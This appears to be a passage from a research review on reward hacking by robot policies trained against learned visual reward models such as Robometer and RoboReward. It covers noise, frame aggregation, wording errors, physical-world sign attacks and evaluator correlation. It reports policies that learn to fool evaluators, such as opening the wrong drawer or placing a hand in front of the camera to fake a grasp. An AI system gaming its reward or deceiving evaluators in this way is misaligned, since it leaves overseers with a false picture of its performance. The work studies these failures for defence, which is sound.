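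This calculation doesn't involve noise, so a perfectly precise arm would also find the broad exploit first and would almost certainly never find the narrow one. The two protections overlap a great deal, because noise makes narrow exploits less rewarding and blind search makes them harder to find, but neither removes the broad ones.

The objection about gradients weakens EOT as evidence, because a policy is unlikely to find the finely tuned patterns that a gradient can construct. But on the selection view, most of the exploits this rules out would disappear anyway. If blind search removes them, adding noise to the channel may make no visible difference, because training would already have settled on a broad exploit.

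Size here means how often the policy produces the exploit, which may differ from how much error the exploit tolerates. A policy trained on human demonstrations hardly ever makes certain movements, so it could miss an exploit that requires them, even one that tolerates a lot of error. The wrong-object failure in the drawer task tolerates a lot of error and is also common.

Noise also gives some protection against narrow exploits that training can find without gradients. A series of small changes, each scoring a little higher, may lead to such an exploit. Blind training can follow that path in a clean channel, and TOMPA's training seems to have done something similar. Execution noise would lower the exploit's average score, so the policy would gain less reward by reaching it.

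### When the search fails

Blind search fails when an exploit is rare and nothing on the way to it raises the score. For example, a robot might be able to fool a reward model by fetching a poster from across the room and holding it in front of the camera. Reaching for the poster, dropping it or carrying it halfway would all score the same as any other failed attempt at the drawer. If eight attempts get the same score, training can't use their values Aᵢ to favor one over another.

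An exploit's width also affects whether blind search can find it. If the exploit's score follows a bell curve with a width of 0.5, an attempt 0.5 away from the ideal movement still gets 61% of the full score. With a width of 0.02, the same attempt gets about 10⁻¹³⁶ of it. The score is effectively flat at that distance, so a policy there has no slope to follow, which makes a narrow exploit hard to approach as well as hard to hit.

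The number of attempts also limits blind search. Even if a rare exploit turns up once in the 5,040 executions of a drawer run, training might not reinforce it enough for it to recur. TOMPA had more attempts to learn from, since one pass through its 10,000 training prompts yields 80,000 scores.

Some common ways of making training easier also weaken this protection. A reward model that gives partial credit for progress rewards more intermediate steps than one that scores only success or failure, and some of those steps may lead to an exploit. Starting a robot on easy versions of a task helps it in the same way that weak versions of KataGo helped the attacker. Simulation also allows many attempts in little time. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million time steps in about eight hours on four processor cores, and that many steps would fill more than 66,000 drawer episodes.

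## Whether scoring whole trajectories makes exploits harder

Current reward models only partly judge whole episodes. Several score just one or two frames, and a model that receives a full video doesn't necessarily require every frame to look right. If reward models did judge whole episodes, attacks that fool a classifier in single pictures would make the danger look greater than it is.

### What current reward models receive

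In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three networks that give a robot feedback while it is still acting. One estimates progress, one detects whether the task is complete, and one identifies which of two frames is closer to the goal. VLAC, which Liang and colleagues tested against Robometer, also compares two frames.

| Reward model | Visual input | Output |
|---|---|---|
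| Robometer | Eight frames, including the first and the current one | Progress and probability of success at each frame |
| RoboReward | Video of the whole episode | One score from 1 to 5 |
| LIV | Final frame | Similarity to the instruction |
| Large Reward Models, progress | Current frame, optionally with the first | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Large Reward Models, completion | Current frame, optionally with the first | 0 or 1 |
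| Large Reward Models, comparison | An earlier and a current frame, optionally with the first | +1, −1 or 0 |
| VLAC | Two frames | Change in progress, from −1 to 1 |

A robot could fool LIV or the completion network with one misleading view. With Wu and colleagues' networks, a single error can also count many times, because the training program gets a new score only every K steps and gives the same reward at every step in between.

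Robometer can use all eight frames, but Luo and colleagues used only its success estimate for the last frame as the reward. In a successful training video, the early frames are labeled "not yet successful" and the final ones "successful", so the network learns to judge whether the task is done at the current frame, with the earlier frames as context. An exploit therefore only has to look like a normal attempt that ends well.

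RoboReward comes closest to what the objection assumes. Lee and colleagues chose to score whole episodes because this was already common in robot training, but they didn't test whether it makes the model harder to fool. To get a score for every step, Liang and colleagues instead ran RoboReward on each frame separately, which turned it into a single-image judge.

### How the scores of frames combine

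Suppose an exploit makes any one frame look like success 30% of the time, independently of the other frames. If the reward model requires all eight frames to look successful, the exploit works with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.007%. If one frame is enough, it works with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%.

Real frames are correlated because the camera, the lighting and most of the room stay the same throughout an episode, and a drawer the robot has opened usually stays open. Suppose that in some share of episodes either all eight frames look successful or none do, and in the rest the frames are independent. Each frame still looks successful 30% of the time overall.

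| Episodes in which all frames agree | All eight needed | At least five needed | Last frame only | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.007% | 6% | 30% | 94% |
| 50% | 15% | 18% | 30% | 62% |
| 90% | 27% | 28% | 30% | 36% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

As the frames become more alike, the rule for combining their scores matters less. Requiring success in all eight frames is a strong defence against a reflection that flickers as the arm moves, but it does almost nothing to stop an exploit that permanently changes the scene. Like execution noise, this requirement filters out narrow exploits but not broad ones.

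Averaging the frame scores doesn't help even against the flickering reflection. The expected average is 30% of the full score whether or not the frames are independent, and training responds to the expected score. A policy loses reward only if the model gives a mixed episode less than its proportional share of the full score.

Robometer and RoboReward each pass the frames through one network that has learned how to combine them, so neither counts votes in this way. Nobody has measured how many of Robometer's eight frames must be misleading for an exploit to work.

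### Road signs that a car remembers

Commercial cars are a real case where the combining rule matters. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from leading car brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector: Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method, RP2, and the later SIB and FTE. They designed each attack on two publicly available detectors, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested each car only on the signs it could recognize, which gave 30 combinations, and made three drives for each.

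Only two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, although the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors that the attackers hadn't used in the design. Both successful combinations involved the stop sign and the same car, and they worked on all three drives.

Wang and colleagues then found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after it was gone. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign for up to a minute, and drove the car past the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed throughout the approach, because one clear view is enough to store the sign, while an attacker who wants the car to detect a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once.

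The researchers turned this into two formulas. They divided the detection distance d into n stretches of road. Let fᵢ be the share of frames in stretch i in which a hiding attack works, and gᵢ the same share for an attack that creates a false sign. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to memorize a sign, each stretch gives it k = d/(nvt) chances to do so. The overall success rates are then

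hiding = Π fᵢᵏ and false sign = 1 − Π (1 − gᵢ)ᵏ.

They measured the frame-by-frame rates on academic detectors and averaged the results over several speeds and memory times. These are the figures for hiding attacks designed with full access to the detector:

| Hiding attack | Average over frames | Calculated rate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

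RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car with memory would almost certainly detect the sign as it approached. SIB also has a version that creates a false sign. In single frames it was weaker than the hiding version, but with memory its calculated success rate is 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding version's 45.1%.

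The formulas assume that each chance to memorize a sign is independent, so they understate how often a hiding attack succeeds if it works either throughout the approach or not at all. The researchers also didn't test false signs on the cars. Memory doesn't clearly explain why so many attacks failed, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled has it. The two successful attacks must have hidden the stop sign for the whole approach, which was about 50 metres and took about 22 seconds at 5 mph, so some attacks do survive a rule that requires success at every moment.

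A false success is the closest equivalent of a false sign for a reward model, so memory like that of these cars would make exploits easier. The low overall success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the attackers never received feedback from the cars' systems, while a policy in training gets scores from the model it has to exploit.

### Ending the episode at the first success

Some robot training programs use the rule that favours exploits most, which is to stop the episode as soon as the reward model detects success. This saves time and spares a person from having to watch, but a single false positive is enough to end the episode as a success. If each check has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, and the program checks after each of the 75 decisions in a drawer episode, the chance of at least one false positive is about 53%.

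Robometer's published recipe penalizes each step, rewards estimated progress, and ends the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Luo and colleagues applied this success test to drawer executions from the version of their experiment that trains only a selector. The test passed 89% of wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer, but only 73% of successes. Training on the full recipe also made wrong-object failures more common.

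Requiring three alarms in a row would cut the 53% in the example to less than 0.01%. It would probably do little about the upper drawer, which stays open and looks much the same at the next check.

A success detector that sees the whole video so far can also report success too early. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, used a general vision-language model, which takes images and text, to judge videos of simulated robot tasks. When the task was to pick up an object and place it somewhere, the model often reported success as soon as the robot had picked it up. When the researchers used the model's judgements to train a policy to fit a nut onto a peg, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task.

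Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the false alarms by changing the instruction. They cut each expert demonstration off at every time step, so that one demonstration of T steps produced T clips, most of them unfinished. A second model proposed new wordings, and the program kept a wording if it raised

share of unfinished clips rejected + 0.01 × share of finished clips accepted.

Because the weight is small, the search mainly optimizes for avoiding false alarms, which should help against premature reports of success. But the clips all show an expert partway through the right task, so they don't test whether the model would reject a robot that finishes the wrong task.

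### What a longer video adds

A video can show failures that a single frame doesn't. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a robot carried a marker towards a pen holder and dropped it. Robometer's progress estimate rose during the approach and fell sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stayed high. Robometer was trained partly on demonstrations played backwards, which teach it to lower its estimate when a robot undoes its progress.

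Liang and colleagues also compared Robometer with RL-VLM-F, which uses a general model to judge which of two final frames better achieves the goal. When two attempts at the same task differed in quality, RL-VLM-F picked the better one 55.5% of the time, barely above chance, while Robometer did so 82.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that longer videos help, because Robometer had trained on robot recordings and the general model had no special training.

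Scoring whole trajectories can also introduce new errors. In expert demonstrations, later frames nearly always show more progress, so a network can learn to estimate progress from a frame's position in the video instead of its content. Liang and colleagues gave Robometer exactly eight frames from every video so that it couldn't treat length as a sign of quality. GVL, another method they tested, shuffles the frames before a general model scores them, to reduce the model's reliance on their order.

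Rescaling scores can cause a similar problem. TOPReward, which asks a general model whether the trajectory completes the task, can rescale its scores within each trajectory. Liang and colleagues skipped this step when they compared trajectories, because otherwise most of them, including failures, would have ended with a score near 1.

A longer episode also gives the policy more behaviours to choose from and can include more intermediate states that look finished. Eight frames capture few of these states, so a longer episode isn't necessarily checked more closely. If the frames are evenly spaced over 300 steps, the robot could knock something over and set it upright again between two frames without affecting the score.

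### Errors in reading the instruction

A reward model has to interpret the instruction as well as the video, and physical limits don't affect the instruction. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (RoboRMBench)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters. They wrote 21,673 alternative instructions for 2,390 recordings of real robots, about nine per recording. Some used synonyms, some changed the sentence structure, and some switched between describing the action and describing the finished state. Three language models checked that each new wording meant the same as the original, and a wording was kept only if none of them objected. In a sample of 210, this check caught 24 of the 25 wordings that human annotators considered different in meaning.

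The reward models scored each recording from 1 to 5 under every wording. Jeung and colleagues counted a contradiction when a recording got a 1 or 2 under one wording and a 4 or 5 under another. The table shows the share of recordings with at least one contradiction.

| Model | Synonyms | Sentence structure | Action or finished state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
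| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 20.4% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15.3% | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| RoboReward-8B | 3.4% | 10.2% | 11.4% |
| RoboReward-4B | 3.4% | 7.2% | 8.6% |

Training on robot videos seems to help a lot. RoboReward-8B, which Lee and colleagues built from a Qwen3-VL model, contradicts itself less than half as often as Qwen3-VL-8B. But it has an advantage here, because the recordings come from the benchmark Lee and colleagues made alongside it and were drawn from the same collections as its training data.

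A recording counts if even one of about nine wordings is contradictory, so these figures are much higher than the chance that a given rewording changes the verdict. For RoboReward-8B, that chance was 4.2% in the last column's test. If such changes were independent, about 32% of recordings would have at least one among nine wordings, but only 11.4% did. The errors therefore seem to cluster on certain recordings, just as frame errors cluster when neighbouring frames look alike.

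The video was identical in every comparison, so execution noise and camera blur didn't contribute to these contradictions. Noise may not average them out in training, because the instruction usually stays the same across episodes. If a certain wording leads the model to accept a failure, the model may accept it every time the robot fails that way. The policy can't choose the wording, but it can learn to produce whatever the model accepts under that wording. Jeung and colleagues didn't train policies, but they found that when models had to pick the best of several recordings, those with fewer contradictions chose better ones, even when their average errors were similar.

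An engineer could score each episode under several wordings and use the lowest score. This might remove errors that depend on one phrase, but it wouldn't fix the drawer task, where the reward model has the opposite problem and hardly reacts when the meaning changes. Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 drawer videos after changing only the instruction given to Robometer:

| Instruction | Robot opened the middle drawer | Robot opened the upper drawer instead |
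|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

Robometer can distinguish opening a drawer from picking up a cup. But when the instruction named the top drawer, it gave a higher average score to videos in which the robot opened the middle one. RoboReward made the same mistake, with averages of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top.

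Both models had trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, and Lee and colleagues had deliberately included near misses, but evidently neither model learned to tell one drawer from another. The frames clearly show which drawer is open, so more frames or a steadier arm probably wouldn't correct the error.

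## What robot experiments with learned rewards have shown

A reward model that confuses two drawers does no harm until a policy learns to exploit the confusion. Researchers have tested whether this happens by training policies against learned rewards, on simulated and physical robots, and checking what the policies did.

### A hand in front of the camera

In an early case from 2017, people compared short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and a network trained on their choices supplied the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes how the robot instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters couldn't tell the difference because, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out, they saw the scene from one angle.

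This exploit needs little precision, because the hand can be at many distances from the camera and a small sideways error still leaves it in front of the object. The action channel contributed to the exploit, because the camera flattened the scene and lost the depth that separates a real grasp from a fake one. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which gave the raters more information about the scene. A more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped, because it would have reproduced the raters' mistake more closely.

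### Reward models that stop learning

People can correct a reward model if they keep checking what the policy does. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained a reward model and a game-playing policy together. The policy played for a while, an annotator compared pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long from the new games, and the reward model trained on those comparisons before the policy played again. The annotator labelled 6,800 pairs in the longest schedule. In most runs, the annotator was a program that knew the game's real score rather than a person.

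If the policy finds an exploit, clips of it soon reach the annotator, who can mark them down. A frozen reward model gets no such correction. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports that when Ibarz and colleagues optimized a frozen reward model, the policy eventually earned a high predicted score but a low real one in the Atari games Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

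An Atari player chooses from at most 18 actions at each step, or about 4.2 bits. This low bandwidth per step did not protect these reward models from exploits, although thousands of steps add up to a lot of bandwidth per game. Ibarz and colleagues added random noise to the reward model's input during its training to prevent overfitting, and their policies still found exploits.

Luo and colleagues froze their reward models too, so nothing corrected Robometer while the drawer policy was learning to exploit it.

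### Coarser actions in simulated traffic

Pan and colleagues ran a more direct test of bandwidth. In their traffic simulator, a policy controls the acceleration of a few cars, while the many others imitate human drivers. They rounded each acceleration command to the nearest multiple of a step size ε. Doubling ε halves the number of available commands, so each command carries one bit less.

When the size of the policy's network was held fixed, finer actions left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. This supports the filtering view, since coarser actions improved behaviour without anyone repairing the reward function. The coarse policy may still have exploited the proxy, but with less damage to the true reward.

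Another of their traffic results shows why coarse actions might not prevent exploits. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Policies with small networks merged their car onto the motorway, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway didn't have to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers in the stopped car stranded. Stopping a car takes no fine control, so a policy with only a few acceleration settings could do the same. The larger networks probably helped the policy find this exploit rather than carry it out.

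In four of the nine pairs of proxy and true reward that Pan and colleagues studied, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. If action resolution has similar thresholds, a coarse channel that looks safe could become unsafe after a small upgrade to the motors.

They also varied the accuracy of a policy's observations. In a simulated epidemic, a policy set the level of social distancing based on test results, without knowing the true number of infections. The proxy reward combined infections with the severity of the restrictions, and the true reward also included their political cost. When the simulator tested more people, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward tended to fall slightly. Poorer information therefore seems to have limited the harm a little, but the noise was in the policy's observations rather than in the execution of its actions.

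The simulator calculated all these rewards from its own variables, using hand-written formulas. No network computed a reward from images, so camera blur could not affect the rewards. Rounding the actions made them coarser but added no randomness. The results are good evidence that bandwidth can affect exploitation, but weak evidence about exploits of a learned visual reward.

### Training a simulated arm on Robometer

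Luo and colleagues ran the most detailed test on a learned reward. Their drawer policy first learned from 167 demonstrations. They tried it on twelve drawer layouts and chose one where it succeeded in three of eight attempts, which left room for improvement. They then trained all 251.7 million weights of the network that generates the movements over 40 rounds of 126 episodes.

For comparison, they trained the same initial policy on a true completion signal. This was the distance the middle drawer had opened by the end of the episode, divided by the 54 mm needed for success and capped at 1. The task, the training algorithm and the number of episodes were the same, so any consistent difference must come from the reward. They tested all the trained policies on the same 512 random seeds and read the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which is not an input to the reward models.

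The table shows percentage-point changes from the initial policy's rates of 17.2% for successes and 14.1% for wrong-object failures. The last column counts every execution that opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, including those that also opened the middle one.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |
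| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |

The action channel did not filter out the exploit. Wrong-object failures ended 9.2 points higher under Robometer than under the true signal (95% margin ±3.8 points). Changing the reward model or adding rewards for progress didn't help, since RoboReward-8B and the published recipe raised wrong-object failures about as much as Robometer's success estimate did and raised success less.

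The result was consistent across runs. The five Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by 9.2 to 13.5 points, while the five completion runs changed them by −0.4 to +4.1 points. If the reward made no difference, the two groups would be unlikely to separate completely, because only 2 of the 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five produce that separation. Three more runs per reward, with new random seeds on another machine, also did not overlap.

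The result also does not depend on where the threshold for a wrong-object failure is set, because the policy was pulling the wrong drawer well open. If the upper drawer has to open 50 mm further to count, nearly as far as a successful pull on the middle drawer, the gap between Robometer and the true signal is still 7.9 points.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on a second layout, starting from a different policy that had already trained on both reward models. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points but also raised wrong-object failures by 3.8 points. With a true signal that rewarded each bit of opening as it happened, success rose by 13.3 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.6 points.

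For this second policy, they also compared 2,560 pairs of test executions from before and after Robometer training. Of the failures that had not involved the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. So the exploit mostly replaced clumsy attempts that had achieved nothing, as the reweighting formula predicts for outcomes that score above the average.

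Luo and colleagues checked whether the exploit depended on exploration noise. They switched the second layout's policies from the five-step procedure used in training to their standard 100-step one, and Robometer training still raised wrong-object failures by 5.0 points. The exploit therefore did not depend on the particular kind of randomness used in training, although the standard procedure is random too.

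These runs provide little evidence about rare exploits, because training only had to make a familiar behaviour more frequent. No run showed this exploit replacing a narrow one that noise had removed.

### The same policies on a real arm

To test whether the exploit would work with real motors, friction and handles, Luo and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the simulated scene around a Franka Research 3 arm. They tested the initial policy, three of the Robometer-trained policies and three of the completion-trained ones, without further training. In each of 120 rounds, the robot ran the initial policy, one Robometer policy and one completion policy in random order. Success now required opening the middle drawer at least 6 cm, and a wrong-object failure required pulling the upper drawer more than 2 cm beyond its starting position.

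Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the initial policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after completion training. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Each Robometer policy failed this way in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each completion policy in 3 to 5. An earlier test with policies from the second layout also found more wrong-object failures with Robometer than with completion training, but it had only one policy per reward and 40 trials for each, too few to be conclusive.

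The run-by-run results also allow a comparison between the same policies in simulation and on the robot.

| Policy | Success, simulated | Success, robot | Wrong object, simulated | Wrong object, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 8.3% |
| After completion training | 31.3% | 20.0% | 15.2% | 10.0% |
| After Robometer training | 26.8% | 17.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |

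In five of the six comparisons, the robot produced the outcome about 60% to 65% as often as the simulator did. This is roughly what the bump model predicts for two behaviours that need similar precision, because the real channel makes both rarer by a similar proportion. The exception is the wrong-object failure after Robometer training, which occurred about 93% as often on the robot as in simulation.

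That exception might mean that Robometer training taught the policies a way of pulling the upper drawer that tolerates error unusually well, as the selection view predicts. The upper drawer also starts partly open, so it may be easier to catch, but that was equally true for the initial policy, whose wrong-object failures fell as much as its successes. The exception could also be due to chance. At 64% of the simulated rate, the Robometer policies would have opened the wrong drawer in about 20 of their 120 trials, and they did so in 29. Nobody predicted this difference in advance, so more trials are needed to tell whether it is real.

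Robometer's scores for the real videos also count against the filtering view. For the initial policy, successes averaged 0.34, wrong-object failures 0.59 and other failures 0.01. In simulation, successes had averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, so moving to a real camera cut the score for correct behaviour by nearly half and barely changed the score for the exploit. The real-video averages are rough because they come from only 13 successes and 10 wrong-object failures. If they are about right, the reweighting formula with β = 0.3 implies that training on the real robot would raise success from 11% to about 19% and wrong-object failures from 8% to about 34%.

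Luo and colleagues didn't train their policies on the real arm, so its errors had no influence on what the policies learned. The trials show that an exploit learned in simulation can work through a physical channel, which many printed attacks on road signs failed to do. They don't show what a policy would learn if it trained through that channel from the start.

### A choice among 24 options

The second version of the experiment restricted the policy much more tightly. Luo and colleagues trained only the selector, which makes one choice per drawer episode among 24 stored sequences of starting numbers. That choice carries at most 4.6 bits.

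They also ran this version on the task of stacking the red cube rather than the decoy, where the selector sees the first camera image before it chooses. Across the two tasks, they trained 20 selectors on Robometer or LIV. They trained some with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the others with GRPO, which compares the scores of executions in groups of four.

Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs. In two combinations of task and reward model, they increased in every run. The table pools the five drawer runs (224 test executions for each type of selector) and the four stacking runs with LIV and a blue decoy (256).

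| Outcome | Untrained selector | Trained on true signal | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer with Robometer, success | 19% | 77% | 7% |
| Drawer with Robometer, wrong drawer | 18% | 4% | 83% |
| Stacking with LIV, success | 32% | 88% | 6% |
| Stacking with LIV, wrong cube | 28% | 7% | 69% |

The 24 options were enough to do either task well. Drawer selectors trained on the true signal succeeded in 77% of executions, better than any of the full policies in the previous experiments. When trained on Robometer's reward instead, selectors with the same 24 options went to the wrong drawer 83% of the time. The low-bandwidth channel allowed both the intended behaviour and the exploit, and the reward determined which one the selectors learned.

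Success fell in both drawer runs that used Robometer and GRPO, from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 executions, although the second drop is within the margin of error. The full policies had become both better at the task and worse at avoiding the wrong drawer. In these runs, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, most of which opened the wrong drawer.

The two versions of the experiment differ in several ways besides bandwidth, so we can't conclude that low bandwidth makes exploits worse. A selector with 24 options can try each one many times and settle on the one that scores highest, while a full policy has to adjust millions of weights and may still be far from its highest score when training stops. The selectors may just have come closer to what Robometer rewards most. That fits the earlier point that a small search space makes the remaining exploits easier to find.

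The narrow channel gave much better results with other combinations of task and reward model. With a blue decoy, selectors trained on Robometer produced fewer wrong-object stacks in all five runs, and successes rose by 31 to 41 out of 64. With a decoy almost as red as the target, the same selectors produced clearly more wrong-object stacks in two of the five runs. The 4.6-bit channel was the same in both cases, so the difference lies in how well Robometer distinguished the cubes.

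The count of 11 probably misses some exploits. Wrong-object failures did not clearly increase in any of the six drawer runs with LIV, and they became less common in four. But in those four runs LIV's score rose without a clear gain in success, and in one of them success clearly fell. The wrong-object failures mostly gave way to other kinds of failure, which LIV apparently scored higher. Counting only wrong-object failures would have made this look like filtering.

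### Learned rewards that worked, and one that did not

Training on a learned reward can work well. Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated robot-arm tasks from Robomimic. They first taught a vision-language model to predict the simulator's measure of progress from videos of whole episodes. Policies trained on these predictions did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. A model that predicted only success or failure led to clearly worse policies. Across reward models, accuracy on new episodes correlated strongly with the success of the resulting policy (r = 0.83).

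These reward models scored scenes from the same simulator they were trained on, which is easier than scoring unfamiliar scenes. Lee and colleagues also measured only task success, which rose in the drawer experiment too. Their results show that a robot can learn from an imperfect reward model, but not that the policies stopped making mistakes the model fails to detect.

Liang and colleagues compared two reward models while training on a physical robot, so real execution noise was present throughout. The robot had to take a bowl from a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They kept the π0 policy frozen and trained a second network to choose the random numbers it starts from. The 24-option selector works on the same principle, but this network has much more freedom because it outputs 256 numbers for every eight actions. Training lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes.

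The reward model also determined when an episode counted as a success and ended. During training, RoboReward classified 51 episodes as successes, but only 6 were. The false positives often involved the wrong object. Robometer classified 18 episodes as successes, all correctly. The robot succeeded in 20% of attempts before training, 55% after training with RoboReward, and 85% after training with Robometer, each measured over 20 trials.

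The natural noise of a physical arm didn't prevent false successes. The policy still improved, even though nearly nine in ten of the successes RoboReward reported were wrong. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to episodes that ended too early and to rewards for the wrong behaviour. They didn't train a policy on a true signal for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the shortfall came from false successes.

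The robot could handle the wrong object in both the bowl and drawer tasks. Robometer rejected this with the bowl but rewarded it with the drawers. A training run without false successes, such as the one with the bowl, is therefore evidence about that task and that reward model, not about what a physical channel does in general.

RoboReward did worse on a two-stage task, in which the robot had to put a piece of corn into a pot in the dish rack and then put the lid on. The initial policy tended to drop the corn near the pot, and RoboReward often gave this the maximum score, which moved the robot on to the second stage. After training with RoboReward, the robot often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack. Its success rate was still 20%, compared with 70% after training with Robometer.

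Noise should help this kind of exploit. The task requires the corn to land inside the pot, but RoboReward gives its top score when the corn lands almost anywhere nearby. An arm with larger errors would miss the pot more often and still earn the reward, so training would do even less to improve its aim. Testing that prediction would require training on the same learned reward at several noise levels. Liang and colleagues used one unmodified arm, Luo and colleagues didn't vary execution noise, and Pan and colleagues varied the coarseness of actions only with hand-written rewards.

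## Whether the surviving exploits are less harmful or easier to catch

On the selection view, the exploits that survive a noisy or narrow channel do as much harm as the ones it removes. Harm can mean that the outcome is far from what the instruction asked for, that the exploit continues outside training, that it also fools other reward models, or that people fail to notice it. An exploit may be bad in one respect and mild in another. For example, the upper-drawer failure continues on a real robot and fools a second reward model, but anyone who looks at the cabinet can see it.

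### Competent behaviour with the wrong result

The harm an exploit does depends on the objects in the task, and a robot that acts competently can do more to them than one that fumbles. A robot that holds its gripper at one exact angle to produce a confusing reflection leaves the drawer closed, and it stops earning a reward when somebody moves the lamp. A robot that opens the wrong drawer has changed the room in a way that somebody may have to undo. Closing a drawer takes a second, but if the instruction were to throw away one of two bottles of medicine, throwing away the wrong one might be impossible to undo.

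Measures of success often don't capture this difference. In the drawer task, the true completion signal is zero both for a robot that opens only the upper drawer and for one that never touches the cabinet.

Broad exploits are also more likely to persist outside training, as the upper-drawer failure did when the policies moved from the simulator to a physical arm. An exploit that depended on the simulator's exact lighting would probably have disappeared in that move.

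### Two checks that the exploit passes

Before trusting a reward model, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Luo and colleagues show that both checks can pass while the policy learns to open the wrong drawer.

The usual measure for the first check is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the reward model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect model gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. On the initial drawer policy's 512 executions, Robometer gets 0.850. When only wrong-object failures are counted, it gets 0.539, with a 95% margin of about ±0.09, which is hardly better than guessing.

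The overall figure is a weighted average. If λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

AUROC (all failures) = λ · AUROC (wrong object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC (other failures).

Only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong object, so λ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against the other failures is 0.914, which makes its overall AUROC 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. On the second drawer layout, the overall AUROC across 20,992 test executions was 0.813, but the AUROC against wrong-object failures was 0.372, so wrong-drawer executions usually scored higher than successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring executions, 13 were wrong-object failures.

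The success rate is also misleading, because it includes executions in which the robot opened both drawers. Over all eight training runs on Robometer from the first starting policy, success rose by 10.0 percentage points, compared with 14.5 under the true signal. About half of the rise under Robometer came from those executions. Successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under the true signal.

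Other exploits fail the second check immediately. In the nut-and-peg task of Gumbsch and colleagues, the predicted reward rose but the policy never succeeded, so measuring real success would have exposed the exploit. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which introduces a reward model for training on physical robots, reports that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly fail this way, with high apparent success and low real success. An exploit is harder to catch when the robot is also getting better at the task.

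### What a second reward model would catch

An engineer could average several reward models, so that an exploit would have to fool most of them. This works best if the models make unrelated errors. The attacks on image classifiers are some evidence that they might, since a pose that fooled one classifier seldom got the same wrong label from another.

Language models that judge text give less reason for it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. When J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

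J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For these ten that comes to about 3.5, and at the same correlation no number of judges could exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.8. The correlation was even stronger among highly accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Replacing weak reward models with better ones may therefore leave an engineer with models that are less independent.

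Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why shared errors are so hard to detect. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. The average of J judges then has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

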